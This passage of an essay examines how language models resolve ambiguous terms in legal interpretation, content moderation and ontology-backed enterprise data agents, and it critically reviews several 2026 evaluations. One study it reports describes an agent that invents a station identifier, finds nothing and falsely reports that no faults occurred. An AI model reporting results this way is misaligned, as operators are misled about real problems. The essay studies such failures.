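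Newer models have reduced the problem of sensitivity to wording. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, which found that GPT-5 with its "reasoning" mode was fairly robust to changes in wording, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, report that leading models are less sensitive to wording than small ones but still give some implausible answers. Schneider worked on several of these critical studies, so this isn't an independent assessment.

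Consistency can make a wrong answer more persuasive. A judge who gets the same reply to five versions of a question may conclude that the meaning is clear, even when people are divided or hold the opposite view. Schneider and Anastasopoulos suggest asking the model for arguments on both sides instead and letting the judge assess them. This seems safer, because a judge can check an argument about paint and water against the policy, but can check a claim about what ordinary speakers think only by asking them.

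### One meaning of "hate speech"

Suppose a platform bans "hate speech" and someone posts that all landlords are parasites. Some definitions cover only attacks on people for traits such as race or religion, which would allow the post, while others cover abuse of any group. If the platform uses a language model to decide whether the post is hate speech, the output will usually be yes or no, and the user may never learn that it depended on a choice between definitions.

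In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to describe what happens when a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle or contest its meaning. They use "ambiguity" to cover vagueness as well as multiple meanings. A platform can deal with multiple meanings by writing down the definition it intends, but that definition will still leave borderline cases and, because of open texture, cases its writers never foresaw.

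They distinguish two kinds of loss. Users may overlook the alternatives, just as anyone who learned the meaning of "toboggan" from ChatGPT would. Users may also overlook cases that fit no category well. Researchers who sort interview extracts by theme often set the awkward ones aside temporarily. These extracts can show that the themes need revising, but they are not set aside when a model assigns every extract to a theme.

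In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of having people review each book. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a borderline case. The law required a decision about each book, so a librarian would also have had to decide on borderline cases, but could have told parents which passage mattered and why, and the parents could have argued about it.

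Models also disagree with one another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite studies by two teams, led by Fasching and Melis, which found that models differ in their implicit definitions of hate speech. Whether a user's post stays up could therefore depend on which company's model the platform bought. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite a test in which Luxi He and colleagues had several models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. When the principle concerned humanity's benefit, the models disagreed in 85% of scenarios. If that figure counts any split among the models, it may overstate how much they differ. Five models that each departed from a common answer in 10% of cases, independently, would disagree in 41% of cases.

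Giving a model a definition reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Casanova and colleagues tested models on toxic content, the models given a definition still flagged too many or too few comments.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' argument about ambiguity collapse doesn't depend on models disagreeing. They say they would be at least as worried if all the models agreed, since agreement could create a false impression that a term has only one correct reading. This is consistent with their objection, which is about who decides and how. So counting how often models disagree can neither confirm nor refute the theory. A better test would measure whether people who see a model's verdict become less aware of other readings than people who see a moderator's. The paper is conceptual and reports no such experiment.

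Institutions also have to settle what words mean. A court can't leave a dispute undecided because "landscaping" has several senses, and a platform must either keep a post or remove it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this but see three differences between institutions and models. One model can apply its interpretation to an enormous number of cases. People tend to treat a model's polished answer as final, whereas they might argue with a person. And institutions usually settle meanings through procedures with named decision-makers, stated reasons and a right of appeal.

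The third difference is the most important, and it is much clearer for courts than for moderation. Like a model, a worker who labels posts from a codebook doesn't publish reasons, and the person who wrote the post won't know the worker's name. Whether a person or a model makes the first decision, the platform could publish its definition, explain removals and hear appeals. The objection is therefore strongest against a platform that gives a model only the words "hate speech" and hears no appeals, and weak if the model is part of a process people can challenge.

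Moderators can also use a model's inconsistency to find borderline posts. Dave Willner has described a system that checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy, much as the nine-wordings experiment did with insurance claims. If the verdicts differ, the system marks the post as borderline and sends it to the policy's writers, who may clarify the wording. The system needs a fairly stable model, since with GPT-4 and all nine wordings it would have marked nearly every insurance claim as borderline. It also can't catch a mistake that the model makes under every paraphrase.

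### From a request to a database query

In business, a machine's categories often affect a number before anyone sees it. A manager types a question in ordinary English, and an AI agent (a language model that can use software tools) turns it into a database query. *AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a three-part ontology. The first part lists the kinds of thing the company deals with and how they are related, the second defines the company's measures, and the third links both to the database's tables and columns.

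Suppose the manager asks, "How many active customers did we have at the end of March?" The agent matches "customers" to a declared type and "active" to a definition or a permitted value, and fills in the date. A separate step checks the resulting plan against the ontology. If the plan passes, the system translates it into a query and runs it. The agent can also ask the manager to clarify the request, or report that the data isn't sufficient to answer it.

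An agent without a definition of "active customer" will probably look for something similar in the database. It might find a field called "status" that accepts the values "active" and "closed", and count the customers marked "active". But the company's departments may use the phrase in different ways (the figures are invented):

| Department | Meaning of "active customer" | Number at the end of March |
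|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The account is still open | 10,000 |
| Finance | Bought something in the past 90 days | 6,200 |
| Marketing | Opened the app in the past 30 days | 4,100 |

The agent returns 10,000. If the manager works in finance and remembers last year's figure as 6,000, the business will seem to have grown by two-thirds, when it grew by about 3%. The query had no errors, every field had the right type, and "active" was a permitted value. Pan and colleagues call this a silent semantic error, in which a query runs successfully but its result has the wrong business meaning.

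An ontology that contained only finance's definition would give this manager the right number but give a marketing manager the wrong one. To answer both correctly, it would need both definitions, and the agent would have to ask which one was meant. Writing the ontology forces the company to notice that its departments use the same phrase for different things, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

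A field's list of permitted values can hide cases that fit none of them. If a customer pauses a subscription for three months and the status field accepts only "active" and "closed", whoever updates the record must choose one, and no query on that field can then find the paused customers. A value such as "other" or "unclear" would keep them separate, as "other" does for an electric skateboard in a GBFS feed. But it would also let hurried staff avoid choosing a more specific value, which worried the medical coders who saw so many "unspecified" diagnoses.

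A forced choice can hurt the person who makes it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a US government tax assistant that asks taxpayers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". Someone with an unusual case has to pick an answer anyway. They may then claim a deduction on the tool's advice and later learn that the law doesn't allow it.

### Tests of agents with ontologies

Most of the 2026 tests of these agents come from people with an interest in the results. Some of Pan's co-authors work for a company, Omaha AIGC, and AgentOnto already has business customers. The team tested AgentOnto on 606 requests about two public datasets, one on economic development and one on air pollution. It answered 87.5% correctly, compared with 55.0% for the best of four other systems running on the same language model.

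Part of that gap came from declining requests that shouldn't be answered as asked. About a quarter of the requests needed clarification or asked for something the data couldn't provide. The best rival, DIN-SQL, returned a result for 98% of requests, so it had to get most of that quarter wrong. But AgentOnto's result is still impressive, because a system that never declined would have scored only about 75% even if it handled every answerable request perfectly.

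A second experiment tested what the ontology contributed. Each method in the table used the same language model, and the last two also received the same ontology:

| Method | Requests handled correctly | Returned results that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Business documents in the prompt | 40.1% | 67.3% |
| DIN-SQL | 55.0% | 44.0% |
| Ontology in the prompt only | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| Ontology used to plan, check and run the query | 95.9% | 5.5% |

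When the model was only given an ontology to read, half of its results were still silently wrong. Results improved much more when the system also built its plan from the ontology's entries and refused to run a plan that failed the check. This fits the earlier evidence that models don't always follow a written definition they are given. However, the reference answers were prepared with another version of the same model, GPT-5.6, so the test will count a mistake as correct if both versions misinterpret a term in the same way.

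Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, found no clear advantage for an ontology over ordinary text. They tested FAOS, a commercial platform with which Tuan is affiliated, on 50 tasks in banking, insurance and other industries. On their main model, Claude Sonnet 4, the average score was 0.58 without any background material, 0.83 with eight paragraphs of plain text and 0.77 with an ontology. The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant. This result is more believable than a favorable one would be, because developers have little reason to make up a result that doesn't help their product.

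The two tests conflict less than they seem to. FAOS puts its ontology in the prompt and doesn't check the answer against it, so it resembles the third row of the table more than the fourth. The plain text also came from the same source as the ontology and was unusually well organised. The benefit came from having the definitions, in whatever format, especially for Vietnamese banking and insurance, which the model presumably knew less about. For some well-known terms, the ontology made answers worse. The score for explaining an insurer's "combined ratio" fell from 0.81 to 0.50. Tuan and Sanyal suspect that the added material crowded out what the model already knew. The same model also graded the answers, so some of the differences may reflect its biases as a grader.

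*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an error that a simple list can prevent. An agent for a simulated factory was asked about faults at the bonding station, whose identifier was S4. The agent invented the identifier "BOND-1", searched for it and found no records. It reported that no faults had occurred, but the station had the highest fault rate on the line that week.

Chethan, who works for Siemens's industrial software business, tested 72 questions in six simulated industries. The agent invented an identifier 43% of the time when it could type anything, but never when it had to choose from a fixed list. The result with the list is close to guaranteed, because the list contains only real identifiers. Chethan concedes that a plain list without any ontology would probably achieve most of the gain. The free-typing condition was also harsh, since the agent had to guess codes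 it hadn't been given. The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent too, because the text attributes 27 empty results to the invented identifiers, while the table counts them separately.

The list stops the agent from inventing stations, but the agent can still choose the wrong real one. It chose correctly in all 72 cases, but Chethan had left out ambiguous questions, such as one about "the third station". If two stations did bonding, an agent that had to choose from S1 to S6 would pick one and return real data, and a wrong pick would be harder to spot than an empty result.

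Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UniDataAgent*, come closest to testing the "active customer" problem. They tested their system on 40 questions from the business of China Unicom, the telecoms company that uses the system and employs most of the team. With an ontology, the system answered 38 correctly, compared with 29 for a version that searched business documents.

The ontology helped least in finding the right meaning. On 22 questions that depended on choosing the correct measure, group of customers or period, it raised the score from 18 to 20. On the other 18, which involved comparing all provinces or combining several measures, it raised the score from 11 to 18. The numbers are small, but much of the benefit seems to have come from making the analysis complete and consistent. The company's documents may already have defined its main measures well enough.

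### What real use and controlled tests each reveal

Controlled tests can count silent errors because the researchers already have the right answers. Companies that use these systems every day usually don't, so they may measure something easier. Pan and colleagues report that during a week of real use by 15 customer accounts at a manufacturer, all 106 of the system's aggregation operations (such as totals and averages) returned some data, up from 84% in earlier tests. This measure would have caught the search for "BOND-1" but not the 10,000 "active customers".

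Real work reveals gaps in an ontology that its builders didn't notice. In an evaluation for the same manufacturer, AgentOnto failed 4 of 24 tasks, and the team traced the failures to a missing rule for adding up market share across price bands. After they added the rule, the system passed all 24. Passing the same tasks after the fix is little evidence that the ontology has no other gaps, but it shows how an ontology can improve when people ask questions its builders hadn't foreseen.

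A model's accuracy may tell us little about how a court decides a case. The chatbots' answers in *Snell* and *Deleon* did not determine who won, so the 17% of insurance claims that GPT-4 got wrong is not a rate of wrong judgments. Judges also ask models questions of a kind that the insurance study didn't test. In an animal cruelty case, Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's appeals court used a model to check whether it is common knowledge that a dog will suffer if its owner shuts it in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat. A model could be good at identifying common knowledge but poor at judging what counts as "landscaping".

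Nobody could have learned from Newsom's opinions alone that the wording of a question affects the models' conclusions. But he published his questions, so Waldon and colleagues could change them slightly and show that the conclusions changed too. Others can't run this test when a judge consults a chatbot without disclosing it.

Controlled tests also revealed instability that an ordinary user would probably miss. In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, an agent answered 29 requests correctly, then got seven of them wrong when it received them again with its ontology unchanged. A manager who asks for a figure once a month might well mistake such an error for a change in the business.

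None of these tests compared a deployed system's definitions with what its users meant. A company could make this comparison by sampling requests each month and asking the people who made them what they meant by "active", before showing them the definition the agent used.
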